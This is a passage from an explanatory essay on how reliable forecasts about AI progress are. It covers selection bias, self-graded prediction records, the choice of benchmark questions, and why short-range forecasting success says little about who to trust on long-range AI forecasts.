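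A list of famous misses exaggerates how wrong forecasters are. Steinhardt's contest became well known because the MATH result was so surprising, and few people mention the forecasts that were about right. Complete records are more informative. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades all its predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025, though it chooses the questions and grades the answers itself.

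The choice of questions also matters. Forecasters often use benchmarks because they are easy to score, even though developers train their models to do well on them. Forecasts about firms' output are harder to settle, and many never get a clear result.

The choice of questions can also skew which errors a test detects. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to date scientific advances. GPT-5.4's guesses were 9.5 months too late on average. But all the advances had already happened by March 2026, so the test could not detect predictions of breakthroughs that never happened.

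Long-range forecasts are the hardest to judge. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. In the 2022 tournament, only 38 of 172 questions had a result by 2025, and the people who did well on those did not consistently hold any particular view about long-term risks. A good record on short-range forecasts is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.
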